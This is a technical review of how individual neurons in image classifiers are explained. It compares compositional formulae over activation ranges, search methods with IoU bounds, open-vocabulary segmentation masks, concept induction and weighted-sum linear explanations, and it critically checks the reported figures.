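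Both teams inspected 128 random neurons by hand, but their figures are not directly comparable because the 31% comes from one formula of ten attributes per neuron and the 85% from five formulae of three attributes each. La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgement was subjective and that the numbers are only an indication.

The figure was bound to rise, because a neuron with more formulae has more chances to fail. Suppose each range has a 31% chance of mixing unrelated attributes, independently of the others. Then 67% of neurons with three specialised ranges would have at least one range that does, and 77% of those with four, even without comparing one range with another. A neuron's ranges are probably not independent, which would make the increase smaller. But the larger number of formulae could still explain much of the difference between 31% and 85%.

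The definition is not quite settled either. In the paper, a neuron escapes the polysemantic label only if the formulae for all its ranges are related. In the thesis, La Rosa leaves out default formulae and requires only that each remaining formula be coherent by itself. By that rule, a neuron with a coherent formula about closets in one range and a coherent formula about windmills in another would not be polysemantic, although neuron 368 is the standard example of polysemanticity across ranges. Both texts nevertheless report 15% for the neurons that pass. (The thesis also gives the corresponding share in Mu and Andreas as 85%, but their own figure is 69%.)

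### Does the network use the weaker activations?

There would be little reason to explain the lower ranges if they had no effect on the network's answers. La Rosa and colleagues tested this by masking the activations of one range at a time in the last convolutional layer and counting how often the predicted scene changed:

| Masked activations | Changed predictions |
|---|---|
| Range 1 | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
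| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |

Masking the highest activations and masking the lower ones change similar numbers of predictions. La Rosa argues that if the network relied only on the highest activations, masking them would change far more predictions, so the lower ranges matter when taken together.

A single weak activation may still matter less than a strong one, because the ranges contain different numbers of activations. Masking the top 0.5% changes as many predictions as masking all of range 2. Masking all of range 5, which includes the top 0.5%, changes only 0.9 percentage points more. The size of each range and the effect of masking the same number of activations at random would help in interpreting these results. The test also doesn't show whether the changed predictions became better or worse. La Rosa and colleagues don't specify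 whether they masked one neuron at a time or all of them together, though changes this large suggest they masked them together.

Range 1 is unspecialised in 93% of neurons, yet its effect is about three quarters as large as the average of the other four ranges, so the network can still use a range that is unspecialised. Many small activations can add up when the network averages over the image, and a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey" doesn't explain what they contribute.

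### The choice of five ranges

Every formula here depends on where K-means puts the boundaries between ranges. La Rosa and colleagues chose K-means over percentiles because a fixed percentage might split activations that share a meaning. If half of a neuron's activations on cars fell in one range and half in the next, the search might miss cars in both.

But K-means has the same weakness, because it groups activations by their values alone, without using what the images show. A boundary falls halfway between two centres whether or not the attributes change there. A method that placed boundaries where the best formula changes would suit the task better, and La Rosa and colleagues suggest developing a clustering algorithm for it. In the thesis, La Rosa explains that K-means was the only option for this much data because more sophisticated algorithms needed too much time or memory.

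The number of ranges is also a choice. La Rosa and colleagues tried 10 and 15 on a sample of 50 neurons:

| Number of ranges | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Repetition is a better reason to prefer five ranges than the falling scores are. With more ranges, fewer than 30% of the formulae were new, and neighbouring ranges often had the same one. The scores are weaker evidence because cutting a range in two lowers detection accuracy almost automatically. If 20% of an attribute's pixels have activations in a range, and a new boundary divides those pixels equally, each half has a detection accuracy of 10%, even though the neuron is unchanged.

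Lu and colleagues ran a stronger check on the customer network's ranges. They replaced each activation with the average of its cluster and confirmed that the network still classified well enough. The same test would work for a scene classifier. If its accuracy dropped sharply, differences within the five ranges would affect its classifications, and one formula per range would be too coarse.

### Fifteen attributes per neuron

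Oikarinen and Weng agree that the weaker activations need explaining, but object that five formulae of three attributes each are hard to understand. A reader has to take in 15 attributes for one neuron, and they interact in complicated ways. They instead use a weighted sum of attributes to predict the activation itself.

The objection is fair, but the explanation is easier to read than a count of 15 attributes suggests. The ranges don't overlap, so a reader who wants to understand a particular activation needs only the three attributes for its range. The reader can also ignore default formulae. In ResNet-18, an average of 1.3 of the five ranges are unspecialised, which leaves about 11 attributes, or fewer if some appear in several ranges. By comparison, the weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng may contain up to ten.

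*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* reports a study in which 100 participants rated formulae for single ranges on a scale from 1 (none of the attributes) to 5 (all of them). Scene formulae based on human annotations averaged 3.53 for whether the attributes appeared in the highlighted regions, 2.98 for whether they had the right level of detail, and 3.13 for whether they were relevant to the task. So people found that a good part of even one short formula didn't fit. The study did not ask anyone to combine five formulae into an account of one neuron, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too hard. Someone trying to understand the whole layer would still have more than 5,000 attributes to read, 11 for each of 512 neurons.

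## How the search method and the list of attributes change the formula

The searches that produced the formulae for the scene neurons tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and they used attributes that people had labelled for other purposes. A different search method or list of attributes can give the same neuron a different formula.

### Skipping formulae that cannot win

For the 1,198 attributes of the full Broden collection, the counting rule of La Rosa and Gilpin gives about 15 billion formulae of up to three attributes. In their tests, plain beam search scored about 54,000 of these per neuron and took 5,929 seconds. At that speed, scoring all 15 billion would take more than 50 years for one neuron. (They put the time at about 400 million hours, or 46,000 years. That figure seems to allow 0.005 seconds for each of the 2.8 × 10¹⁴ elementary operations they count, not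 for each formula.)

Computing an IoU exactly is slow because the program has to combine masks pixel by pixel over thousands of photographs. Computing an upper limit from a few stored counts is much quicker. If a candidate's limit is lower than a score the search has already found, that candidate cannot be the best, so the search can skip it.

La Rosa and colleagues used this idea to make five searches per neuron affordable. They call their limit MMESH, short for Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic. For every photograph it uses the size of each attribute's mask, the overlap of that mask with the neuron's mask, and two rectangles. The outer rectangle is the smallest one that contains the attribute's mask, and the inner rectangle is the largest one that fits inside it. The limit combines the largest overlap the formula could have with the smallest mask it could have:

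| Formula | Largest possible overlap with the neuron's mask | Smallest possible mask |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | the two overlaps added, up to the size of the neuron's mask | the larger of the two masks, or more if the outer rectangles show that they are partly separate |
| A AND B | the smaller of the two overlaps | the area that the inner rectangles are certain to share |
| A AND NOT B | A's overlap, or the part of the neuron's mask outside B if that is smaller | A's mask minus the area that the outer rectangles share |

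Suppose the neuron's mask has 100 pixels in a photograph. "Lamp" covers 60 pixels, 40 of them in the neuron's mask, and "bed" covers 500, with 30 in the mask. The formula "lamp OR bed" then overlaps the neuron's mask by at most 70 pixels and covers at least 500, so the IoU is at most 70/(100 + 500 − 70), or 0.132. This limit is too high, because an overlap of 70 requires lamp and bed to be separate, while a total of 500 requires lamp to lie inside bed. If the outer rectangles of lamp and bed don't touch, the formula must cover 560 pixels, and the limit falls to 70/590, or 0.119. For a whole dataset, the program sums these quantities over all photographs before dividing.

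The search then scores candidates, highest limit first, and stops when the next limit is too low for a place among the formulae it keeps. Since the limit is never below the true IoU, the search ends with the same formula as plain beam search. With 847 attributes from ADE20K, MMESH scored an average of 39 formulae per neuron (standard deviation 155) instead of 37,979, and took 38 seconds instead of 450. With 25 attributes, it was slower than plain beam search, because working with the rectangles took longer than scoring every candidate.

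### A search that guarantees the best formula

MMESH finds the best formula only among those that beam search would consider. La Rosa and Gilpin removed this restriction with better limits, which distinguish pixels with one label from pixels with several.

The search can count pixels with one label exactly for any formula without checking the masks again, because that label determines whether the formula is true. For example, if a pixel's only label is "grass", then "grass OR animal" and "grass AND NOT animal" are true of it, and "grass AND animal" is false. Only the count of pixels with several labels is uncertain, so the search computes a lower and an upper limit for it.

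The ten photographs from the first section can serve as ten pixels. The neuron's mask for the upper range was photographs 1, 2 and 3, which all have several attributes. These are the counts for each attribute:

| | Animal | Grass | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the neuron's mask | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Outside it, with several attributes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside it, with one attribute | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A photograph with only one attribute cannot match "animal AND grass", so the only possible matches outside the mask are photographs 6, 7 and 10, which have several attributes. All three photographs in the mask have both attributes, so the overlap is 3. Of the three outside, two have "animal" and two have "grass", so at least one and at most two have both. The IoU is therefore between 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60 and 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The true value is 0.75.

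For "animal OR night", the overlap is again 3. The photographs with one attribute add exactly 2 outside the mask, and those with several add two or three more. The IoU is therefore between 3/8 (0.38) and 3/7 (0.43). Since the IoU for "animal AND grass" is at least 0.60, a search for two-attribute formulae can discard "animal OR night" without scoring either formula.

The search could not discard "animal OR night" if a third attribute were allowed. Adding an attribute with AND might remove every photograph outside the neuron's mask and keep all three inside it, so the upper limit for longer formulae that start this way is 3/3, or 1. Because the search has to keep formulae like this one, guaranteeing the best formula takes a lot of computation, even though each limit is quick to calculate.

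The full search keeps a queue of formulae, ordered by an upper limit on the IoU that each could still reach. It first estimates this limit from totals over the whole dataset. When a formula comes to the front, the search replaces the estimate with a tighter one computed photograph by photograph. If the formula is still in front, the search extends it with every attribute and connective, or scores it if it is complete. Whenever the best guaranteed score rises, the search deletes every formula whose upper limit is lower. It ends when the queue is empty, so no formula it deleted could have scored higher than the one it returns.

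La Rosa and Gilpin compared the methods on 50 neurons of the ResNet-18 scene classifier, using the top 0.5% of activations and up to three attributes. The table gives the average number of formulae scored exactly per neuron, with the time in brackets:

| Attributes | Plain beam search | Beam search with MMESH | Guaranteed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes: 25, never overlapping | 716 (3 s) | 121 (10 s) | 1 (0.1 s) |
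| ADE20K: 847, never overlapping | 37,979 (450 s) | 39 (38 s) | 1 (91 s) |
| Broden: 1,198, often overlapping | 53,775 (5,929 s) | 43 (102 s) | 47 (5,768 s) |

When labels never overlap, the limits are exact and the search needs to score only the best formula. The formulae are also simpler, because AND is never true and AND NOT changes nothing, which leaves only labels joined by OR. On Broden, which is much harder, the search scored 47 formulae but also computed limits for about 128 million others, nearly 1% of all possible formulae. It took about as long as plain beam search and more than 50 times as long as MMESH.

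### What beam search misses

With the Broden attributes, the guaranteed search and beam search returned different formulae for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. In slides for their 2026 conference talk, La Rosa and Gilpin also reported 26% for a fourth network, EfficientViT.

Some of the beam search formulae they call suboptimal have exactly the same IoU as the formula from the guaranteed search. Excluding those ties, beam search missed a formula with a higher IoU for about 7% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet, 28% in DenseNet-161 and 24% in EfficientViT.

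The gains are small. Among the neurons whose formulae differed, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Averaged over all neurons of the ResNet-18 layer, the gain is about 0.0004. Both DenseNet-161 means are close to 0.04, and La Rosa and Gilpin consider a neuron below that level uninterpretable and its best formula not worth finding.

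A small change in IoU can still mean a large change in the formula:

| Neuron | Beam search | IoU | Best formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 30 | balcony OR control tower OR dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony | 0.1001 |
| ResNet-18, 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
| ResNet-18, 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |
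| DenseNet-161, 22 | attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed | 0.0473 | (wall OR ceiling) AND attic | 0.0537 |

The last row shows how beam search can miss a formula. To build "(wall OR ceiling) AND attic", it would have to keep "wall OR ceiling" after the second step. But walls and ceilings fill a large part of most indoor photographs, so this pair has a very low IoU with a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels. Beam search starts from "attic" instead and excludes floors and beds. Both formulae pick out roughly the upper parts of an attic, but "(wall OR ceiling) AND attic" names those parts directly. Formulae with many exclusions may therefore result partly from the order in which the search adds attributes. Beam search gave a ResNet-18 neuron the same attic formula in the study by Mu and Andreas.

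The formula with the highest IoU is not always the most sensible one. For neuron 39, beds and pillows belong together more obviously than pillows, pool tables and swimming pools. For neuron 41, meat goes better with a butcher's shop than pink mountains do, and the difference in IoU is only 0.0004. Scores this close could easily reverse order on new photographs. The search guarantees the best formula only for the photographs it used.

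### An exclusion that no photograph could test

The tied formulae reveal a different problem. For one neuron, beam search returned

(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room

and the guaranteed search returned

(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

The first formula implies that a ball pit in a dining room would not put the activation in the range, and the second implies that it would. The two formulas have identical masks because no photograph in the dataset has both labels. La Rosa and Gilpin call the exclusion of ball pits in dining rooms "unverified" and the second formula correct.

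They are right about the exclusion, but the second formula is no better supported. The two formulae make opposite predictions about the missing photograph, and their equal IoU gives no reason to prefer either. More photographs of the same kind would probably not help, because both labels name scenes and a photograph normally has only one scene label. Testing the predictions would require pasting a ball pit into a photograph of a dining room and measuring the neuron's activation.

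Some ties are harmless, such as the one for ResNet-18 neuron 92, where "(highway OR bridge) AND NOT sky" and "(highway AND NOT sky) OR bridge" both have an IoU of 0.044. These formulae differ only for pixels that are both bridge and sky, and such pixels hardly make sense. A reader can find the risky exclusions by counting how many pixels each "AND NOT" removes from each part of the formula. If the count is zero, the exclusion is an artefact of how the formula was put together.

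### What "optimal" assumes

The guarantee holds only for formulae the search allows. Each attribute may appear only once, and the search builds formulae from left to right, adding one attribute at a time. With three attributes this excludes little, though "A AND NOT (B AND C)" is impossible. With four, it rules out formulae that join two pairs, such as "(A OR B) AND (C OR D)", just as in beam search. The search also doesn't allow a bare NOT.

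The guarantee is also relative to the chosen activation range, the maximum formula length and the use of IoU as the score. If IoU favours attributes of the wrong size, the guaranteed search will still return the formula with the highest IoU, despite this flaw in the measure.

The method is also poorly suited to sentence pairs. Nearly every pair has many attributes, so the method has few or no single-label inputs to count exactly. La Rosa and Gilpin expect the search to be much slower on this kind of data.

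For most purposes, beam search seems good enough, since it finds the best score for most neurons and comes close for the rest. In a test on ADE20K with up to 20 attributes per formula, beam search took 0.42 minutes per neuron with La Rosa and Gilpin's limits, compared with 27 minutes with MMESH. The guaranteed search is more useful for checking a few neurons whose exact formula matters.

### The same neurons on different photographs

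The photographs and their labels can change an explanation far more than the search does. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* explains the same 50 neurons of the Places365 network with several probing datasets, all labelled by people. These are the mean IoU scores for the weakest and strongest activation ranges:

| Probing dataset | Range 1 (lowest) | Range 5 (highest) |
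|---|---|---|
| Mapillary Vistas | 0.304 | 0.053 |
| Cityscapes | 0.294 | 0.050 |
| ADE20K, 847 attributes | 0.218 | 0.098 |
| Pascal-Context, 459 attributes | 0.177 | 0.077 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.152 | 0.078 |

The first two datasets contain street scenes, where a few labels such as road, building and sky cover most of each picture. A formula made of such labels matches a wide range well by chance, which probably explains the high scores in range 1. The strongest activations are harder to explain with street scenes, perhaps because a network trained on 365 kinds of place has many neurons for things that streets don't contain.

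The ranges also change, because k-means sets their boundaries from the activations on the probing dataset. Range 5 may therefore start at a different value for each row of the table. Fixing the boundaries before comparing two datasets would show which formula each dataset gives for the same interval.

### Letting a model draw the masks

Labelling every pixel by hand is expensive, so only a few datasets have suitable masks. The open-vocabulary method replaces human annotators with a segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel. *Open vocabulary* means that the model accepts any words the user types, including names of things that weren't among its training labels. It can do this because it builds on models trained to match images with text.

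The user writes one or more lists of attributes, such as one of colours and one of objects. For each list, the segmentation model gives every pixel the attribute that fits best. A pixel can therefore be both "red" and "car", but not both "car" and "van" if these are on the same list. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

On ADE20K, which has human masks for comparison, the method scored about as well with the model's masks as with human ones for the Places365 neurons. In range 5, which covers the strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human masks. However, the two sets of formulae shared only 56% of their attributes in that range, compared with 86% in range 1 and 91% in range 2, where default formulae are common.

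Many of the differences are minor. One neuron's formula has "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with the model's masks, and both labels probably refer to the same kind of object. In other cases the two attributes, such as traffic lights and roads, often appear in the same photographs. But 19% of all the attributes differed with little or no such connection. The paper suggests that these neurons often respond to a visual pattern that neither list has a word for.

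### A bird classifier and a pool table

The benefit should be greatest where no human masks exist. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* tests this on a ResNet-50 trained to identify bird species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. It compares explanations of the network's 2,048 neurons based on three sources: scene photographs from ADE20K with human masks, bird photographs with a segmentation model limited to a fixed list of everyday things, and bird photographs with an open list of species, colours, shapes and body parts.

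With the scene photographs, some neurons matched "pool table" (IoU up to 0.328) and "car" (IoU up to 0.22). These scores are far higher than the average of 0.077 for bird attributes in the same range. The paper calls such matches hallucinations of the bird network.

The matches may still correctly describe how the neuron responds to scene photographs. An IoU of 0.328 means that its strongest activations on those photographs fall largely on pool tables, perhaps because of the tables' colour or texture. This does not show that the neuron detects pool tables when the network processes bird photographs. K-means sets the activation ranges separately for each dataset, so the strongest activations on scenes may even be weak compared with those on birds.

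The participants in the paper's user study also rated formulae for the bird network, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

| Photographs and attributes | Mean IoU, range 5 | Attributes appear in the highlighted regions | Attributes are relevant to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human masks | 0.052 | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed list | 0.029 | 3.83 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open list | 0.077 | 3.32 | 4.30 |

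The large difference in relevance ratings, 1.51 against 4.30, is weak evidence about the neurons. Participants judged whether an attribute would help to tell bird species apart, and a species name or wing colour would help with that regardless of the neuron it is assigned to. A random formula made from the bird list might also have been rated highly. The ratings for whether the attributes appear in the highlighted regions are better evidence about the explanations, and on those the open list scored only slightly higher than the scene photographs.

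The fixed list did best on that question because its formulae often contain "bird" or "animal", and almost every picture shows a bird. In range 5, its formulae covered 67% of the activations, but only 3% of the pixels they matched fell in the range. These formulae correctly describe the highlighted regions but are nearly useless for telling neurons apart.

### New errors from the segmentation model

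The segmentation model must assign every pixel an attribute from the list, even if none fits. On ADE20K, it often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines, so a neuron that responds to tanks could receive a formula about arcade machines. People can spot such an error by looking at the pictures, but they are less likely to notice when a mask is slightly too large or the model confuses two similar birds.

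Errors shared by the two networks would be harder to detect. Suppose a scene neuron responds to any smooth blue surface, and the segmentation model tends to label smooth blue surfaces as water. The formula "water" would then get a high IoU, although neither network distinguishes water from blue paint. Human masks would not label painted surfaces as water, so the IoU would be lower and reveal the error. One could check for such errors by having people label a small sample of the photographs and recomputing the formula's IoU on that sample.

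Different segmentation models also give different results. The mean IoU for the bird neurons in range 5 varied from 0.042 to 0.077 across five models. The highest-scoring model had an advantage because *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* refined the list of bird attributes for that model and reused it for the other four.

One advantage of the method is that users can refine a formula by adding attributes to the list. The first formula for neuron 1 of the Places365 network was about trade names and brands, with an IoU of 0.093. The neuron seemed to activate on shops and shop windows, which were not on the list. After the user added these attributes, the new formula included them and the IoU rose.

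The paper argues that refinement keeps explanations faithful because the search leaves out any new attribute that doesn't match the neuron. This protects against a bad guess, but a user who tries many attributes on the same pictures may still find one that matches by chance. Scoring the final formula on pictures the user has not seen would show whether refinement really improved the explanation.

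### Two million candidate labels

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, had already combined a very large list of attributes with a check on new images. Their list was a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and explained the 64 neurons of a layer near the output, each of which gives one activation per photograph.

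For each neuron, they compared two groups of photographs from ADE20K. Photographs in the positive group activated the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and those in the negative group to at most 20%. They linked each photograph to the hierarchy through the names of its objects, without using the objects' positions. A program then proposed a label by *concept induction*, a form of logical reasoning that looks for a class description that fits the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

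The proposed label for neuron 1 was "crosswalk". The neuron's maximum activation was 10.90, so the cut-offs were 8.72 and 2.18. To test the label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for crosswalks and ran 186 of the results through the network. The activation was at least 8.72 for 165 of them, or 88.7%. They counted a label as confirmed if this share was at least 80%, a limit they admit is arbitrary.

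They confirmed 20 labels, which is 31% of the 64 neurons. The share is higher among neurons that respond at all, because some had an activation of zero for every photograph. These six neurons show how the labels fared:

| Neuron | Proposed label | Coverage on ADE20K | Active on new images of the label | Active on new images of other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace AND coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
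| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 48 | road | 0.984 | 100% | 73.9% |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 6 | dishcloth AND toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| 58 | plank AND casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

*Coverage* is the share of positive and negative photographs that the label sorts correctly. It was above 0.96 for every active neuron, including those whose labels failed completely on new images. A likely reason is that negative photographs far outnumber positive ones for some neurons. With 10 positive and 990 negative photographs, a label that is true of none of them would have a coverage of 0.99.

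The confirmation test is much stricter, but it only measures whether the label leads to a high activation. Neuron 43 passes with "central reservation", although it is also active on 85% of the images found for other labels. Knowing that a picture shows a central reservation therefore barely helps predict this neuron's activation. The label for neuron 41 is far more informative, even though it scores lower on the confirmation test.

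## Which activation ranges affect an image classifier's output

A formula can match a neuron's strongest activations well but explain little of the neuron's effect on the network's output if most of that effect comes from weaker activations. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of the effect comes from the strongest activations in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then proposed explanations that cover all of a neuron's activations.

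### Setting a neuron to zero, image by image

They set one neuron at a time to zero and ran the ImageNet validation images through the network again. For each image, they compared the answer and the *loss*, a number that is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The *impact* of a neuron on image x is

I(x) = ½ · [ΔAcc(x) − ΔLoss(x)]

ΔAcc for an image is a score divided by the number of images the intact network gets right. The score is 1 if the answer is right only with the neuron, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. ΔLoss is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the total loss over all images. A positive impact means the neuron helps.

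They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation, averaged over the whole image. *Top Impact* is the share of the neuron's total effect that comes from the highest-ranked images:

TI(β) = sum of |I(x)| over the top share β of images ÷ sum of |I(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. Averaged over all neurons, the top 0.2% of images carry 1.5% of the effect, the top 10% carry 31%, and the top half carry 77%. Subtracting these figures from one another gives the effect of each band of images:

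| Images, ranked by activation | Share of the effect | Effect per image (average = 1) | Effect per image, last block only |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 2% to 10% | 21.2% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10% to 50% | 46.0% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| bottom half | 22.5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

An image with a very high activation affects the output several times more than an average one, but there are so few of these images that most of the total effect comes from other images. MILAN, which writes a caption for a neuron, uses the 15 images that activate the neuron most, which account for 0.26% of the effect. CLIP-Dissect, which picks a label using a model that matches images to text, uses the top 100, which account for 1.5%.

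No exact figure of this kind exists for the formulae that Mu and Andreas found, because their range is the top 0.5% of activations at single positions, and these positions can be spread over far more than 0.5% of the images.

The effect is more concentrated in later layers. The top 10% of images account for 12% of it in the first layer, which is almost an even spread, and 39% in the last block of layers.

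Replacing activations with zero may also exaggerate how much there is to explain at lower activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4.5 on two images and 0.5 on 98 others, and its effect is proportional to the change in activation. Setting it to zero then attributes 16% of the effect to the top two images. But a constant could supply most of the 0.5 regardless of the image. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average (0.58) instead attributes half of the effect to the top two images. Top Impact measured this way would be a better guide to which activations need an explanation in terms of attributes.

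### A weighted sum of attributes

Oikarinen and Weng call their weighted sum a *linear explanation*. It has no cut-off, so nobody has to choose a range. They build it in three steps.

The first step is to build a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each image, where each entry is the probability that the image has the attribute. One version of the table uses the ImageNet labels and broader categories, such as "dog" for all the breeds. The other uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, with its scores rescaled to match the ImageNet labels as closely as possible. This version can include any attribute that can be named, and the list used has 8,438 attributes.

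Next, they fit a weight w for every attribute by minimising

Σ (predicted activation − actual activation)² + λ · [0.99 · Σ|w| + 0.005 · Σw²]

The penalty on |w| pushes most weights to exactly zero, but too many attributes remain for a readable explanation.

A greedy search therefore builds the final sum. It takes the ten attributes with the highest weights, tries adding each one, and keeps the one that gives the best predictions. It stops at ten attributes, or earlier if no candidate raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by at least 0.02. The sums for the last block of ResNet-50 have four to five attributes on average, and finding each sum takes about four seconds.

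They fit the weights on 70% of the images, use another 10% to decide which attributes to add, and test the result on the remaining 20%. This protects against chance matches much better than scoring a formula on the images used to find it.

A single label can leave out part of what a neuron responds to. Network Dissection labels one neuron "screen", while CLIP-Dissect labels it "aquarium". The sum based on ImageNet labels covers both concepts, with weights of 2.41 for coral reefs, 2.01 for coelenterates (such as jellyfish), 1.85 for digital clocks, 1.19 for fish and 0.42 for invertebrates. The SigLIP version also includes "fluorescent" and "darkness", so the neuron may simply respond to glowing shapes against a dark background.

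### Neuron 136

The sum for neuron 136, whose activations are highest on snow scenes and lower on dogs, begins

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled

The three earlier methods that Oikarinen and Weng compare (Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect) explain only this neuron's highest activations and miss the dogs.

The dogs could easily matter more than the snow classes to the network's overall accuracy. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. The three snow terms cover four classes, because "sled" includes both bobsleds and dogsleds, so they have 200 images, while the dog breeds have about 5,900. If the neuron's activation on every dog were a third of its activation on snowmobiles, and its effect were proportional to its activation, its total effect would be about ten times as large on the dogs as on the snow classes.

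Whether snow and dogs are two separate roles is less certain. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, so a husky in the snow counts only as a dog. If many of the dogs with raised activations are in snow, the neuron may respond to snow in both cases. Comparing the neuron's activations for the same breeds indoors and on snow would settle this.

### Predicting activations on new images

Oikarinen and Weng test explanations by *simulation*, an idea they took from work on language models. A different SigLIP model from the one that helps write the explanations estimates how likely each attribute is to appear in a new image. The predicted activation is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by its attribute's weight. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over all test images (10,000 for ImageNet). A one-label explanation is treated as a sum with one attribute.

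| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Sum, dataset labels | Sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The sums score about twice as high as the best earlier method, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

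Most of the lead on ResNet-50 comes from using more attributes. When Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) limited every method to one attribute per neuron in *Beyond Top Activations*, the SigLIP version scored 0.24, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.19, and the label-based version scored 0.18.

The scores also depend on the simulator. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced it with CLIP, an older, related model, the SigLIP sums fell from 0.38 to 0.30 and the label sums from 0.29 to 0.25. The gap between them shrank from 0.09 to 0.05, so part of the SigLIP version's advantage probably came from using a simulator of the same family. Both still did better than the earlier methods.

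In the three earlier blocks of ResNet-50, the SigLIP sums score between 0.22 and 0.27. The effect is also spread most evenly over the images in these blocks, so the explanations are weakest where the lower activations matter most. The scores are low partly because the attributes describe whole images, while neurons in early layers respond to small details at particular positions.

### What an ablation score of 0.07 means

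A second test puts the predictions to work. Oikarinen and Weng replace a neuron's activation with the predicted one and let the rest of the network run. They compare the resulting change in loss with the change from replacing the activation with its average:

ablation score = 1 − (total change in loss with predictions ÷ total change in loss with the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for every image scores 0. For ResNet-50, the SigLIP sums score 0.073, the label sums 0.043, and the earlier methods at most 0.022. Even with the best explanations, the disturbance is 93% as large as it would be if the neuron had its average activation for every image, so the network can't be expected to behave the same if an explanation replaces the neuron.

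A score this low sounds like a separate failure, but it is about what a correlation of 0.38 would lead one to expect. If predictions have a correlation of r with the true activations, the best rescaling still leaves errors √(1 − r²) times as large as those from predicting the average. If the change in loss is proportional to the error, the ablation score should be about

1 − √(1 − r²)

This expression gives 0.074 for r = 0.377 and 0.044 for the label sums (r = 0.292), almost exactly the measured values. It is close to r²/2 when r is small, which explains why Oikarinen and Weng found a quadratic relationship between the two scores. An explanation would need a correlation of 0.87 to reach an ablation score of 0.5.

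A neuron's attributes can be right even if its score is low. Neuron 136 may well respond to snowmobiles, but its activation varies among snowmobile pictures and among the thousands of pictures that show none of its attributes, and the sum predicts almost none of that variation.

Oikarinen and Weng give three possible causes of the low scores: poor explanations, a poor simulator, or neurons that have no simple explanation. They think the neurons are a large part of the problem. Explanations of some neurons in the vision transformers reach correlations above 0.9, which supports this view, since the method can evidently produce a high score when a neuron is simple enough. But some low-scoring neurons may also be simple and respond to a pattern that is missing from the list of attributes.

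### Sums and formulae

Oikarinen and Weng prefer sums to formulae because an activation is a number, and a formula needs a cut that turns it into yes or no. A sum keeps the magnitudes, but it has a weakness of its own, which two imaginary neurons make clear. Suppose that each of these four kinds of image is equally common:

| Image shows | Neuron P | Neuron Q | Best sum for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither dog nor snow | 0 | 0 | 1 |
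| dog only | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| snow only | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| dog and snow | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The sum "1 × dog + 3 × snow" gives neuron P's activation exactly. The formula "snow" perfectly matches activations above 2 but leaves out the neuron's weaker response to dogs. Three ranges, each with its own formula, could describe all of the neuron's activations, but the two weights are much easier to read.

Neuron Q responds to dogs only when there is no snow. The formula "dog AND NOT snow" exactly matches the images with activations above 2. The best weighted sum, 1 + 2 × dog − 2 × snow, has a correlation of 0.82 with the activations but is off by 1 for every image, because it must change by the same amount for a dog whether or not there is snow. The sum still ranks "dog only" highest, so a cutoff of 2 would pick out the right images. If a neuron responds when exactly one of the two attributes is present,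 no cutoff works, because the best sum is a constant.

Adding "dog without snow" to the list of attributes would solve the problem for Q. But 8,438 attributes form about 36 million pairs, so one would have to guess which combinations to include. The greedy search makes exclusions harder still because it tries the attributes with the highest weights first, so it would probably never try "snow" with a weight of −2. With "dog" alone, the correlation would be 0.58.

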